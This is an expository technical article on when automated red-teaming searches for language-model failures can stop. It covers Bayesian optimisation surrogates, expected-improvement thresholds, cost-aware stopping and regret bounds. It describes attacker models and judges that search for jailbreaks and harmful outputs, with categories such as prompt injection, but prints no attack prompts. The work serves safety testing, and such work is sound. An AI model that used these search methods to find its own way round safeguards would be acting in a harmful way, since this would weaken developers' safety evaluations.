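# When can an automated search for AI model failures stop? Bayesian optimisation stopping rules and red-teaming

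## Searching for model failures as an optimisation problem

Automated red-teaming uses software, often another language model, to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. Developers run these searches before they release a model and turn the failures they find into new tests and training data. The search has no natural end, because nobody can try every prompt and a long run of harmless responses could mean either that the model is safe or that the search missed the inputs that cause failures. Each test also takes time and money, so someone has to decide when to stop and then state what the search established.

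Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function when each measurement is slow or expensive. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018), engineers have used it since the 1960s, and it spread through machine learning after 2012 as a way to tune neural networks. It is relevant to the stopping problem because it uses a statistical model to predict the function's value at points not yet measured. One can use that model to calculate how much improvement is likely to remain, and stop when the amount is small enough. However, the vast majority of runs continue until a preset budget runs out, according to *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024).

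### The loop and its score

In a red-teaming campaign, meaning one complete run of a search, the software repeatedly sends prompts to the target model, the model under test. A judge, usually another language model, scores each response. The software uses that score to choose the next prompt, whereas a fixed benchmark uses the same prompts regardless of the scores.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version built at Microsoft Research. Before each round, the software reads its record of earlier rounds and picks one of 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection or hallucination. One model writes a test for that category, the target responds, and the judge records whether the response was a failure and how severe it was. After a first pass through all the categories, the software picks by Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures, it draws a random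 number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, then tests the category with the largest draw. A category with 8 failures in 20 tests yields draws averaging 0.41. A category with one test and no failures would still get a larger draw about 36 percent of the time, so the search keeps returning to categories with few tests. Campaign lengths were fixed in advance at 1,000 rounds for text tests and 3,200 for tests of tool-using agents.

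Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a game between attacker models and the target, in which the attackers optimise the judges' scores as their reward. The game yields thousands of informative examples an hour. The software deliberately returns to areas where it has already found failures, so the percentage of tests that fail in such a campaign is not the percentage of ordinary conversations that would fail, as Zhang and colleagues state explicitly.

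To turn the loop into an optimisation problem, one needs a number for each prompt. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, define the judge as a function J that takes a request and a response and returns a score between 0 and 1. On their rubric a clear refusal scores 0, mixed or borderline content falls between 0.3 and 0.6, and detailed help with serious harm scores above 0.9. If M(x) is the target model's response to prompt x, the failure score of that prompt is

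f(x) = J(x, M(x)),

and the search for the worst failure becomes the search for

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in the search space X.

The prompt x* has the highest failure score. A response counts as a failure when its score passes a failure threshold λ, which the testers choose.

Nobody can write f down as a formula, and a tester who sees only the target's text cannot compute the slope of f. Each value requires one run of the target and one of the judge. People designed Bayesian optimisation for problems with these features. Frazier's other typical conditions fit less well: a continuous function, an input with at most about 20 dimensions, and a few hundred evaluations. A prompt is a string of words, so testers usually convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then treat distance between embeddings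 as distance between prompts. Whether failure scores vary smoothly over that distance is an empirical question.

The search space has to be narrowed too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, found the set of all possible inputs far too large to search, so they worked from prompt pools, which are fixed lists of candidate inputs. The largest pool held a million inputs. Because the list is fixed, a tester can identify exactly which of its inputs are still untested.

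The score is not fully reliable. Shamsi and colleagues ran both the target and the judge with some randomness, so the same prompt could score differently on a second try. In that case f(x) has to mean a prompt's average score, and each test returns f(x) plus noise. Zhang and colleagues had other models review their judge's decisions. The reviewers largely agreed on whether a test had failed, but less consistently on how large the risk score should be. That matters for stopping because some rules require only the verdict, while others depend on score differences of a tenth of a point.

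### A model of the untested prompts

With 500 tests and 10,000 prompts, a search has to estimate the scores of the other 9,500. It does this with a surrogate, a statistical model that is quick to run and predicts the score of every untested prompt, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the standard textbook, defines it in the chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. Here there is one random variable per prompt, its failure score. A mean function and a kernel fully specify the model. The mean function μ(x) is the expected score of prompt x before any testing, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores of prompts x and x′.

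Suppose the search has tested the prompts Xₜ and observed the scores yₜ. The surrogate's prediction for any other prompt x is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

μₜ(x) = μ(x) + k(x, Xₜ) (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (yₜ − μ(Xₜ))

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, Xₜ) (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(Xₜ, x)

where K holds the covariances among the tested prompts, τ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, an evaluation framework from Google DeepMind, apply these formulas to failure scores. The last bracket of the mean formula is a list of surprises, the amounts by which tested scores missed their expected values. The prediction for x starts at the prior mean and shifts according to the surprises at prompts correlated with x. The variance starts at its prior value and loses whatever those correlated tests explain.

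The variance formula does not include the observed scores yₜ. With a fixed kernel, the surrogate's uncertainty therefore depends only on which points were tested, so five hundred erratic scores reduce it exactly as much as five hundred orderly ones at the same points. Erratic scores can raise the uncertainty only if the user re-estimates the kernel from them, which introduces errors of its own.

So a great deal rests on the kernel. It encodes what Rasmussen and Williams call a basic assumption, that inputs close together are likely to have similar values, and it also defines what "close" means. The most widely used kernel is the squared exponential,

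k(x, x′) = v · exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where v is the prior variance, r is the distance between the two prompts and ℓ is the length scale. The length scale is roughly how far one has to move before the score can change significantly. Suppose the surrogate starts with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.15 everywhere, and a single noise-free test returns 0.60. The predictions for other prompts then depend on their distance from the tested one:

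| Distance from the tested prompt | Correlation | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 1 ℓ | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 3 ℓ | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A test barely reduces the surrogate's uncertainty about points two or more length scales away. *The Kernel Cookbook*, by Duvenaud, gives a similar rule of thumb, that one should not expect to extrapolate more than one length scale from the data. If the length scale ℓ is large, 500 tests can support conclusions about a pool of 10,000, but if ℓ is small, most of the pool remains as uncertain as it was before testing.

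Lee and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used the Matérn family of kernels, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential. Where other models have already answered the same prompts, Huang and colleagues also compute the covariance directly from those models' scores instead of from text distance, so two prompts count as similar if earlier models tended to fail on both.

### Choosing the next test, and what remains to be found

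The surrogate predicts scores, but something still has to pick the next prompt. An acquisition function αₜ(x) gives each candidate a value based on the surrogate's current predictions, and the search tests the candidate with the highest value:

xₜ₊₁ = argmax αₜ(x), over the untested x.

The most common choice is expected improvement. With f⁺ for the best score so far ("best" in this setting means most harmful), it is

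EIₜ(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

the average amount by which a test of x would beat the record, counting any shortfall as zero. It rises with the predicted mean and with the uncertainty. It has a known weakness, which Garrido-Merchán (2025), in *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization*, describes: it tends to favour regions that already look good, and can leave the neighbourhood of an optimum unexplored.

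Huang and colleagues use a different function to collect failures. Its value is σₜ²(x) if μₜ(x) + βσₜ(x) ≥ λ and zero otherwise, where a larger β lets more uncertain prompts meet the threshold. Among the prompts that might plausibly fail, the search tests the one with the most uncertain prediction. The function does not use the record f⁺, so a prompt that would only equal the worst known failure is still worth testing.

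Simple regret measures how far a search for the worst failure still has to go:

rₜ = max f(x) over all x in X − max f(xᵢ) over the tested xᵢ.

Simple regret is the gap between the worst behaviour in the search space and the worst behaviour found. Nobody knows its value during a campaign, because nobody knows the worst behaviour in the space, but the surrogate model gives a probability distribution for it. One can use the surrogate to simulate many score functions that agree with the tests so far, find the maximum of each, and count how often the gap is small. Wilson's (ε, δ) rule builds on this idea and stops the search when simple regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability is calculated under the surrogate model, and Wilson warns that a bad model is liable to stop the search much too soon or far too late.

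### Three meanings of "exhausted"

In this example, a team has tested 500 prompts from a pool of 10,000. The highest score so far is 0.60, and the failure threshold is 0.5. The surrogate gives each of the 9,500 untested prompts a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The team sets its tolerances at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so it wants to be 95 percent sure that no prompt in the pool scores above 0.70. For simplicity, the example assumes that the scores have no noise.

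Real predictions would vary from prompt to prompt. A surrogate makes identical predictions when the untested prompts are all several length scales from any tested prompt, so that the 500 tests provide little information about them beyond the general level of the scores. The failure threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the predicted mean, the best score is 2 above it, and the level of 0.70 is 2.67 above it. Since the judge's scale ends at 1, the simple regret cannot exceed 0.40 whatever the surrogate predicts. The normal distribution extends past both ends of the scale and puts about 2.3 percent of its probability on scores below zero.

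The mean and standard deviation describe each prompt separately. A claim about the whole pool also depends on the correlations between the untested prompts. The 9,500 untested prompts are more likely to include a high score if they are unrelated than if they are near-copies of each other, because near-copies would all score about the same.

Suppose the team now wants to declare the search exhausted. The word could stand for any of these claims:

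| Claim | In symbols | What a stopping rule has to bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing much worse than the worst known failure exists | rₜ ≤ ε | The simple regret |
| No input above the failure threshold remains untested | f(x) ≤ λ for every untested x | The chance that at least one untested prompt is a failure |
| The next test is unlikely to find a new kind of failure | Discovery probability below a chosen level | The chance that a randomly drawn test shows an unseen kind |

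A search can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Suppose 400 of the 9,500 untested prompts would score 0.55 and the rest would be harmless. The worst failure in the pool is then already known, so the simple regret is zero, but 400 failures remain. If each were a new kind of failure, the next random test would have a 4.2 percent chance of revealing one; if all were variants of a known failure, the chance would be zero. Suppose instead that one untested prompt would score 0.95 and reveal a new kind of failure, while the others would be harmless. The next random test would have a 1 in 9,500 chance of finding it. The team could truthfully report that this test is unlikely to show anything new, even though the simple regret is 0.35.

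In the example, the claim that no untested failures remain is the strongest, since it would make the other two true as well. It is also the hardest to support, because a stopping rule for it has to account for the whole superlevel set, the set of all inputs whose score lies above the threshold, and every untested prompt with a moderate chance of failing weakens the claim. A rule based on simple regret is easier to satisfy because it can ignore any number of prompts that might score 0.55 or 0.65, since none of them would exceed the best score by more than ε.

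Estimating the chance of finding a new kind of failure requires different evidence. A team can sort the failures into kinds and count how often each has occurred, without a surrogate or a measure of distance between prompts. This works only if the tests are random draws, and those in a campaign like that of Zhang and colleagues are not, because it deliberately returns to productive categories. Such a campaign also has no fixed pool of prompts, since a model writes new ones in every round. The claim that no failure remains untested therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which prompts could have come up.

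## Stopping when the expected improvement is small

A search that picks its tests by expected improvement already estimates how much the next test will add. The simplest model-based stopping rule ends the search once that estimate is small for every untested prompt. The rule takes little computation and can show that further tests are not worth running, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that no worse failures remain.

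### The formula and the rule

If the surrogate predicts a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ for an untested prompt, one can write the prompt's score as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Let

z = (μ − f⁺) / σ.

This is the distance from the record f⁺ to the predicted mean, in standard deviations, and it is negative when the prediction lies below the record. A test beats the record by σ(Z + z) if Z is greater than −z, and otherwise adds nothing. Averaging over Z gives

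EI = σ ∫ (u + z) φ(u) du, for u from −z to ∞

= σ [φ(z) + zΦ(z)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The u part of the integral comes to φ(z). The other part is z times the probability that Z exceeds −z, which is Φ(z).

Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, gave this closed form and worked out its slopes. A small rise in the predicted mean raises EI by Φ(z) times the rise, and a small rise in the standard deviation raises it by φ(z) times the rise. A prompt with a low predicted score can therefore keep a sizeable EI if the surrogate is uncertain enough about it. EI also stays above zero for as long as σ does, so a search that waited for it to reach zero would have to test everything. The rule needs a threshold κ:

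stop when max EIₜ(x) < κ, over all untested x.

With a fixed prompt pool, this check is exact because a computer can evaluate the formula for all 9,500 untested prompts. In a continuous space, finding the largest EI is itself a hard optimisation problem.

In the simplest version, the threshold κ is a constant fixed in advance. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites Marco Locatelli's 1997 work on one-dimensional search as an example. In 1998, Jones and colleagues made the threshold relative, stopping when the largest EI fell below 1 percent of the best value found. On two of their four standard test functions, the search stopped with an error above 1 percent. One of these was the hardest function, with six input dimensions, where the search stopped after 84 evaluations but needed 121 to come within 1 percent. Requiring the condition to hold twice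 in a row reduced both errors to about half a percent.

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Regret for Expected Improvement over the Best-Observed Value and Stopping Condition*, describe their work as the first analysis of a stopping criterion for EI, although the rule was then twenty years old. They studied noisy measurements, where f⁺ could be the highest score observed or the highest mean the surrogate predicts. Earlier theory had covered the second option. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a search using the first also converges, meaning that its average regret per test shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, it was also more accurate and needed less computation.

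A single low EI value is not a reliable sign of convergence, because EI does not fall steadily. Grunloh and Lee (2025), in *Determining Convergence for Expected Improvement-Based Bayesian Optimization*, plotted a version of EI over several runs. On the Lockwood problem, the values varied so much that a simple threshold could have stopped the search within the first 50 iterations, long before it had settled. They attribute the dips to the search staying briefly in a local optimum. They instead use control charts, a tool from manufacturing, and stop only when recent EI values are stable as well as low. Xie and colleagues use a cruder fix, which is to forbid stopping during the first 20 evaluations, when the surrogate's estimated parameters are still changing a lot. In harder search spaces, they also average the signal over 20 iterations.

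### The 216 prompts that might beat the record

For every untested prompt in the running example, z = (0.30 − 0.60) / 0.15 = −2, and

EI = 0.15 × [φ(−2) − 2Φ(−2)] = 0.15 × [0.0540 − 0.0455] ≈ 0.0013.

With a threshold of 0.01, the team should stop, because the EI is only about one-eighth of that. The relative rule of Jones and colleagues gives the same result, because its threshold is 1 percent of 0.60, or 0.006, and the EI is below that too.

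However, the surrogate gives each untested prompt a 2.3 percent chance, Φ(−2), of scoring higher than the worst known failure. Across 9,500 prompts, about 216 would be expected to do so. This is consistent with the small EI, which is the chance of beating the record multiplied by the average margin when that happens, here 0.023 × 0.056. EI describes a single test, so it does not depend on the number of prompts. With a pool of 95,000 prompts and the same predictions, EI would still be 0.0013, but the expected number of record-beating prompts would be about 2,160.

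The average number of untested prompts that beat the record is 216 however the prompts are correlated, but the correlations affect how far the true number is likely to be from that average. If the untested prompts are unrelated, the true number will almost certainly be between 170 and 260. If they are near-copies of each other, there is a 97.7 percent chance that none of them beats the record and a 2.3 percent chance that nearly all of them do.

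The threshold rule cannot distinguish these cases because it uses the EI of each prompt separately. Jones and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced their version, writing that one really wants the expected improvement from sampling all the remaining points, which is larger than the figure for any single point. In the example, testing all the remaining prompts would raise the record by an average of about 0.28 if the prompts are unrelated, more than 200 times the EI of a single test, but by close to 0.0013 if they are near-copies.

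EI also leaves out what a test could reveal about other prompts. Suppose the next test returns exactly 0.60. That does not beat the record, so it counts as zero improvement. But it would raise the prediction for an untested prompt half a length scale away, as in the earlier table of distances, and that prompt's EI would be about 0.014, which is above the threshold. One more test could therefore have given the team a reason to continue, but the stopping rule did not account for that possibility.

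Noise in the judge's scores can also make further testing look less useful than it is, because the record score may be partly luck. If the prompt with the record score of 0.60 would average only 0.50 over repeated runs, measuring improvement from 0.50 gives an EI of 0.0064, five times the EI measured from 0.60. Running the record prompt a few more times before applying the rule is an easy precaution.

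### The threshold as a price

The threshold of 0.01 used so far is arbitrary. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022), by Makarova and colleagues, notes that choosing such a threshold may be less intuitive than choosing a number of iterations or a time limit. Some rules instead set it from the data, for instance as a fraction of the median EI early in the run. The relative version of Jones and colleagues has the odd effect of making a red-teaming search easier to stop as the failures it finds get worse, because κ rises with the record.

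Xie and colleagues argue that the right threshold is the cost of a test. They start from the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A searcher faces a set of closed boxes. Each costs something to open and holds a prize of unknown size, drawn from a known distribution. The searcher may open the boxes in any order and stop at any point, but keeps only the best prize found. In a prompt pool, the boxes are the untested prompts and the prize in each is its failure score. The cost c(x) of testing prompt x has to be in the same units as the score.

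Weitzman's solution gives each box an index g(x), the value that satisfies

E[max(f(x) − g(x), 0)] = c(x).

If the record were exactly g(x), the expected gain from opening the box would equal the cost of opening it. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest index first and stop when the record is at least as high as every remaining index. In the running example, with a cost of 0.01 per test, every untested prompt has an index of about 0.47. The record of 0.60 is higher, so the searcher stops.

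This looks like a different rule from the EI threshold, but the two are equivalent. Expected improvement over a baseline falls as the baseline rises. If the record f⁺ is at or above g(x), the expected improvement over f⁺ is therefore no greater than the expected improvement over g(x), which is c(x) by definition. The argument also works in reverse. So the record has reached every index exactly when

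EIₜ(x) ≤ c(x) for every untested x,

and if all tests cost the same, that cost is the threshold κ.

Weitzman's proof of optimality requires that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. A surrogate uses correlations between prompts, so the proof does not carry over. Xie and colleagues recompute the indices after every test and prove a weaker result, that on average the simple regret plus the total cost of testing is no higher than if the search had stopped after its first test.

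The proof relies on the fact that, until the rule stops the search, the chosen test always has an EI at least equal to its cost. Under the model, a test's EI is the average amount by which it raises the record. Over the whole campaign, the average total cost of the tests after the first therefore cannot exceed the average total rise in the record. Any rise in the record reduces regret by the same amount, so these tests cannot increase the average sum of cost and regret.

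Many red-teaming campaigns would not meet the theorem's conditions. Its averages are all calculated under the surrogate, so they hold only if the surrogate is right. The search must also choose tests whose EI is at least their cost, as it does when it selects them by the index or by the ratio of EI to cost. When Xie and colleagues combined their rule with Thompson sampling, which Zhang and colleagues used to pick risk categories, the search often reached its cap of 200 tests before the rule stopped it.

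Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee only compares the rule with a search that runs a single test, which is not hard to match. Xie and colleagues show that no better general guarantee is possible. If each test costs as much as the whole range of possible scores, no improvement can exceed the cost of a second test, so stopping after the first is optimal. A team that followed the rule in that case would know almost nothing about the other 9,999 prompts in its pool.

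The stopping threshold depends on the price of a test and how much the team would pay for an improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that the team would pay $1,000 to raise its worst known failure score by 0.1. If an automated test costs 5 cents, its cost in score units is 0.000005. The EI of 0.0013 is far above that, so the search should continue. If each test needs $50 of expert review, the cost is 0.005, which exceeds the EI, so the search should stop. The surrogate and the 216 expected record-beaters are the same in both cases, so stopping on this basis means only that another test isn't worth its price, and doesn't show that the failures are absent.

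The original threshold of 0.01 is very high as a cost per test, because it makes 100 tests cost as much as the difference between a harmless response and the worst possible one. The theorem also limits the average total cost of a campaign. If the first prompt has an expected score of 0.30, the record can rise by at most 0.70 from there, and a campaign with this cost per test should run for no more than 71 tests on average. The team in the example has already run 500, so either it values finding a worse failure more than the threshold implies or it has run too many tests.

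Teams that cannot put a value on a higher score can derive a stopping threshold from their budget, although the threshold then mostly restates the budget. Xie and colleagues show that average spending stays within the budget if the threshold, which is the minimum expected gain per unit of cost, equals the largest expected gain divided by the budget left after the first test. For 1,000 tests of equal cost and a possible gain of 0.70, the threshold is 0.70 / 999, or about 0.0007 per test. The example's EI is above that, so the team would continue.

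The formula also assumes that every increase of 0.1 in the score is worth the same. In safety testing, a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses the failure threshold of 0.5 and may matter far more than a rise from 0.75 to 0.85. Xie and colleagues suggest that the score could be transformed to reflect such a preference, but they leave this to future work. Under any transformation, a second failure as bad as the first would still have no value under this rule, because it does not raise the highest score found so far.

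### What a small expected improvement implies

In *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization*, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined whether a low EI implies a low simple regret, and vice versa. They use the EI rule to end simulated searches, which serve as training data for a model that learns to choose tests. The surrogate is correct by construction in those simulations, and they state that their guarantee does not extend to the real function.

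For the step from small regret to small EI, they prove that for every prompt

EI(x) ≤ |μ(x) − f(x)| + max(f(x) − f⁺, 0) + σ(x)/√(2π).

The three terms are the surrogate's error, the true improvement available at x, and about 0.4 times the surrogate's uncertainty. When the regret goes to zero, only the available improvement has to go to zero with it. EI is guaranteed to go to zero everywhere only if the surrogate's error and uncertainty also go to zero everywhere, and a search that concentrates on promising regions doesn't guarantee that.

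This rule can be slowest to stop on the models with the least to find. Suppose the worst score in the whole pool is 0.35 and the search has already found it, so the regret is zero. If the surrogate still gives prompts far from those tested a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, each has an EI of 0.038, which is above a stopping threshold of 0.01. The search will continue until it has tested prompts near most of the pool, or until the low scores lead the team to re-estimate the kernel with a smaller variance.

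The step from small EI to small regret matters more for a safety claim. Zhang and Chen assume that every true score lies within b standard deviations of its prediction. The improvement available at a prompt is then at most its EI times a constant that depends only on b. They also show that no smaller constant would work in general. The constant grows very quickly with b, as the first three rows below show. The last row applies their formula to the example, where b must be about 4.5 to cover all 9,500 prompts at once with 95 percent confidence.

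| Largest error allowed, in standard deviations (b) | Constant | Possible improvement when every EI is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 283 | No useful limit on a 0-to-1 scale |
| 4.5 | about 110,000 | No useful limit on a 0-to-1 scale |

The growth comes from prompts with a low predicted mean and a large uncertainty. Their EI is tiny because they will probably score low, yet their true score could be far above the record. A red team most needs to worry about these prompts, such as an unusual style of request that resembles nothing tested so far. To use EI to limit the possible improvement to 0.1 across the whole pool, the team would need every EI to be below about one millionth.

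Zhang and Chen also give a bound for individual prompts. If the surrogate is correct, the chance that a prompt beats the record by at least *a* is at most its EI divided by *a*. An EI threshold of 0.01 therefore limits each prompt's chance of beating the record by 0.1 or more to 10 percent. Across 9,500 prompts, that still allows up to 950 to do so on average.

Wilson ran into the same difficulty in experiments with a close relative of the EI rule, which stops when the expected gain from one more trial is negligible. He wanted searches to end within 0.1 of the optimum at least 95 percent of the time. On functions drawn from the surrogate's own model, this required dividing the tolerance of 0.1 by 2¹⁵, giving a threshold of about 0.000003. He found that value by trying successive powers of two after the runs were complete, when the true optimum was known. A team in the middle of a campaign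 can't do this because it doesn't know the optimum. Wilson also notes that the quantity compared with the threshold can't naturally be interpreted as a probability of being close to the optimum.

The surrogate can provide a better answer without EI. Zhang and Chen point out that their bounds are never sharper than a simpler calculation, which subtracts the record from the highest score any prompt could plausibly have. In the example, 4.5 standard deviations above the mean is 0.975, so the worst failure in the pool could plausibly exceed the known one by 0.375. Regret-based rules stop the search when a gap of this kind is small enough.

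## Stopping when the regret is provably small

A rule that bounds the simple regret addresses the safety claim more directly than expected improvement does, because it covers every untested prompt at once. Most published versions come with a proof that the remaining regret is probably small when the search stops, but the proofs assume that the surrogate describes the scores correctly. In the running example, two assumptions about how the untested prompts are correlated lead to opposite decisions about whether to stop.

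### Ranges that cover the whole pool

These rules rely on a range for each prompt that should contain its true score. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived the ranges that later work builds on. Under the surrogate, the chance that a prompt's score lies more than √β standard deviations from its predicted mean is at most e^(−β/2). With |D| prompts in the pool, the chance that at least one score falls outside its range is at most |D|e^(−β/2). This union bound holds however the scores are correlated.

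Each test changes the predictions, so Srinivas and colleagues make the ranges hold in every round. They allow a total error probability of δ and give round t the share 6δ/(π²t²). The shares add up to δ over an endless campaign. Setting |D|e^(−β/2) equal to the share for round t gives

βₜ = 2 ln(|D| t² π² / 6δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score then lies between these two limits in every round:

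Lₜ(x) = μₜ(x) − √βₜ σₜ(x)

Uₜ(x) = μₜ(x) + √βₜ σₜ(x)

In the running example, |D| is 10,000, t is 500 and δ is 0.05, so √β is about 7.1. The upper limit for each untested prompt is 0.30 + 7.1 × 0.15 = 1.36. The judge's scale ends at 1, so the ranges don't rule out any score.

To rule out scores above 0.70, the team would need σ to fall from 0.15 to about 0.056 for every untested prompt, assuming the predicted means stayed at 0.30. With the squared exponential kernel, a single noise-free test reduces σ that far only for prompts within about 0.4 length scales of the tested prompt. The 500 tests in the example are several length scales away from the untested prompts.

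The multiplier is as high as 7.1 partly because the team checks the ranges after every test. If the team had decided in advance to check only once, at test 500, the factor t²π²/6 would disappear and √β would be 4.9. With ten planned checks, it would be 5.4. For the single check, using the exact normal probability instead of e^(−β/2) would reduce √β to about 4.5, the figure used earlier to cover all 9,500 prompts. Even with a single check, σ would have to fall below 0.09.

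The union bound does not work directly on a continuous space, which has infinitely many inputs. Srinivas and colleagues place an imaginary grid over the space and assume the function is Lipschitz continuous with high probability, meaning that its slope stays below some constant. The function then cannot rise far between grid points, so the union bound only has to cover the grid. The resulting β grows with the number of dimensions, and in a 768-dimensional embedding, √β would be well over 100.

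### The gap between upper and lower limits

Makarova and colleagues, in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, turned these ranges into a stopping rule. They were minimising the error of machine-learning models. For a search that looks for high scores, their rule computes

Gₜ = max Uₜ(x) over the whole pool − max Lₜ(xᵢ) over the tested prompts

and stops when Gₜ is below a tolerance. If every score lies within its range, the worst failure in the pool scores no more than the highest upper limit. The worst failure found scores at least as much as the highest lower limit among the tested prompts. The simple regret therefore cannot exceed Gₜ. This argument does not depend on how the search picks its tests, so a team could apply the rule to a search that picks them at random.

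In the example, the record has no noise, so its lower limit is 0.60. The gap is 1.36 − 0.60 = 0.76, or 0.40 if the team uses the fact that no score exceeds 1. Both figures are well above the tolerance of 0.1, so the team should continue.

Makarova and colleagues also suggest how to choose the tolerance. In their application, the measured error is only an estimate of the error on new data. If the estimate is never off by more than e, the true shortfall of the chosen solution is at most 2e plus the measured regret. Reducing the regret far below e gains little, so they stop when the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the estimate. A judge's score is also only an estimate of how harmful a response is. If the judge can be off by 0.1 and the measured regret is 0.1, the worst prompt in the pool could still be 0.3 worse than the one the team reports.

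The choice of β determines how much the guarantee is worth. Makarova and colleagues justify their ranges by treating the score function as fixed rather than random, and assuming that it has a bounded norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This is a space of functions built from the kernel, and the norm measures how rough a function is by the kernel's standards. Srinivas and colleagues proved that ranges of this kind are valid with

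βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ),

where B limits the squared norm and γₜ is the maximum information gain, the most that t tests could reveal about the function. At test 500 with δ = 0.05, √β would be about 484 even if B were zero and γₜ were only 1.

A search with a multiplier that large would never stop. In their experiments, Makarova and colleagues instead used the formula for a finite set, replacing the size of the set with the number of hyperparameters, and divided β by 5. Wilson used the same formula when comparing their rule with his. For prompts in a 768-dimensional embedding, it gives √β of about 3.0. In the example, the upper limit for an untested prompt falls to 0.75 and the gap to 0.15. The gap reaches the tolerance of 0.1 once σ falls from 0.15 to 0.133, and one noise-free test lowers σ at least that far for every prompt within about 1.2 length scales.

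Almost all of this reduction comes from the division by 5. With the true pool size of 10,000 in the formula, √β would still be only 3.2. Makarova and colleagues took the factor of 5 from experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, who found by cross-validation that a smaller β improved their search. That result supports using a smaller β to choose the next test, but it does not show that the scores stay within the narrower ranges. If the untested prompts in the example are independent, about 13 of them should exceed an upper limit set at 3.0 standard deviations. A gap below 0.1 calculated this way is a useful signal, but it does not come with the 95 percent guarantee. In one set of Makarova and colleagues' own tests, the regret was within the tolerance in 80 to 90 percent of the runs that stopped.

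The gap can also stay wide when there is nothing left to find. Wilson describes an extreme case in which the same point has both the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit. Suppose repeated runs put the average score of the record prompt at 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and every other prompt is certainly harmless. With √β at 7.1, the gap between the record prompt's own upper and lower limits is 0.28, so the search continues even though the regret is zero.

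### The bound for GP-UCB

Srinivas and colleagues also used the ranges to choose tests. Their method, Gaussian process upper confidence bound (GP-UCB), always tests the prompt with the highest upper limit. The resulting bound on regret depends only on the surrogate's uncertainty about that prompt before the test.

Let x* be the worst prompt in the pool and xₜ the one that GP-UCB picks. If all the scores lie within their ranges, then

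f(x*) ≤ U(x*) ≤ U(xₜ),

where the second step holds because xₜ has the highest upper limit. The score of xₜ is also at least L(xₜ). Subtracting one from the other gives

r = f(x*) − f(xₜ) ≤ U(xₜ) − L(xₜ) = 2√β σ(xₜ).

Here σ(xₜ) is the uncertainty just before the test. Once the search has tested xₜ, the worst failure found is at least as bad as xₜ, so the simple regret is also at most 2√β σ(xₜ).

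Srinivas and colleagues then added up the regret over T tests and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most

√(C T β_T γ_T),

where C depends only on the noise. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_T grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1). The average regret per test therefore shrinks towards zero, and the search eventually meets any tolerance. With hundreds of dimensions, "eventually" could be far beyond any budget.

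For a prompt with σ = 0.15, the GP-UCB bound in the example is 2 × 7.1 × 0.15 = 2.1, more than twice the length of the scale. To bring the bound down to 0.1, σ(xₜ) would have to fall to 0.007. Under the gap rule, it had to fall only to 0.056. The GP-UCB bound depends only on the uncertainty, while the gap rule also uses the scores, and the team has already found a prompt scoring 0.60, well above the predicted 0.30.

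Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, reduced this bound by roughly a quarter to a third in their worked cases and built a stopping rule on it. Their rule stops when

(√β + √η) σ(xₜ) − (√β − √α) τ/√(t + τ²) + 1/tˢ ≤ ε,

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. The largest saving comes from replacing one √β with the smaller √η. GP-UCB has already chosen xₜ when the rule uses its lower limit, so that limit has to hold for one prompt and not for the whole space. Wang and colleagues also use exact normal probabilities, and count only errors in the direction that would make the regret larger.

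The term with τ uses the fact that a limited number of noisy tests cannot remove all uncertainty about the worst input. The last term allows for the distance between grid points. At each check, a small optimisation program chooses η, α and s to minimise the left side while keeping the total error probability below δ. In one four-dimensional case with 20 tests and σ(xₜ) = 0.01, √β is 10.2 and √η is 3.7, and the bound falls from 0.203 to 0.138.

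When this rule stops the search, the input just tested is within ε of the worst one with probability at least 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues also prove that the search stops after a finite number of tests, because GP-UCB's average regret shrinks towards zero. Their improvements help less with a finite pool, because its β is already smaller. In the running example, the multiplier of σ falls from 14.2 to about 12.3, so σ(xₜ) would have to fall to 0.008 instead of 0.007.

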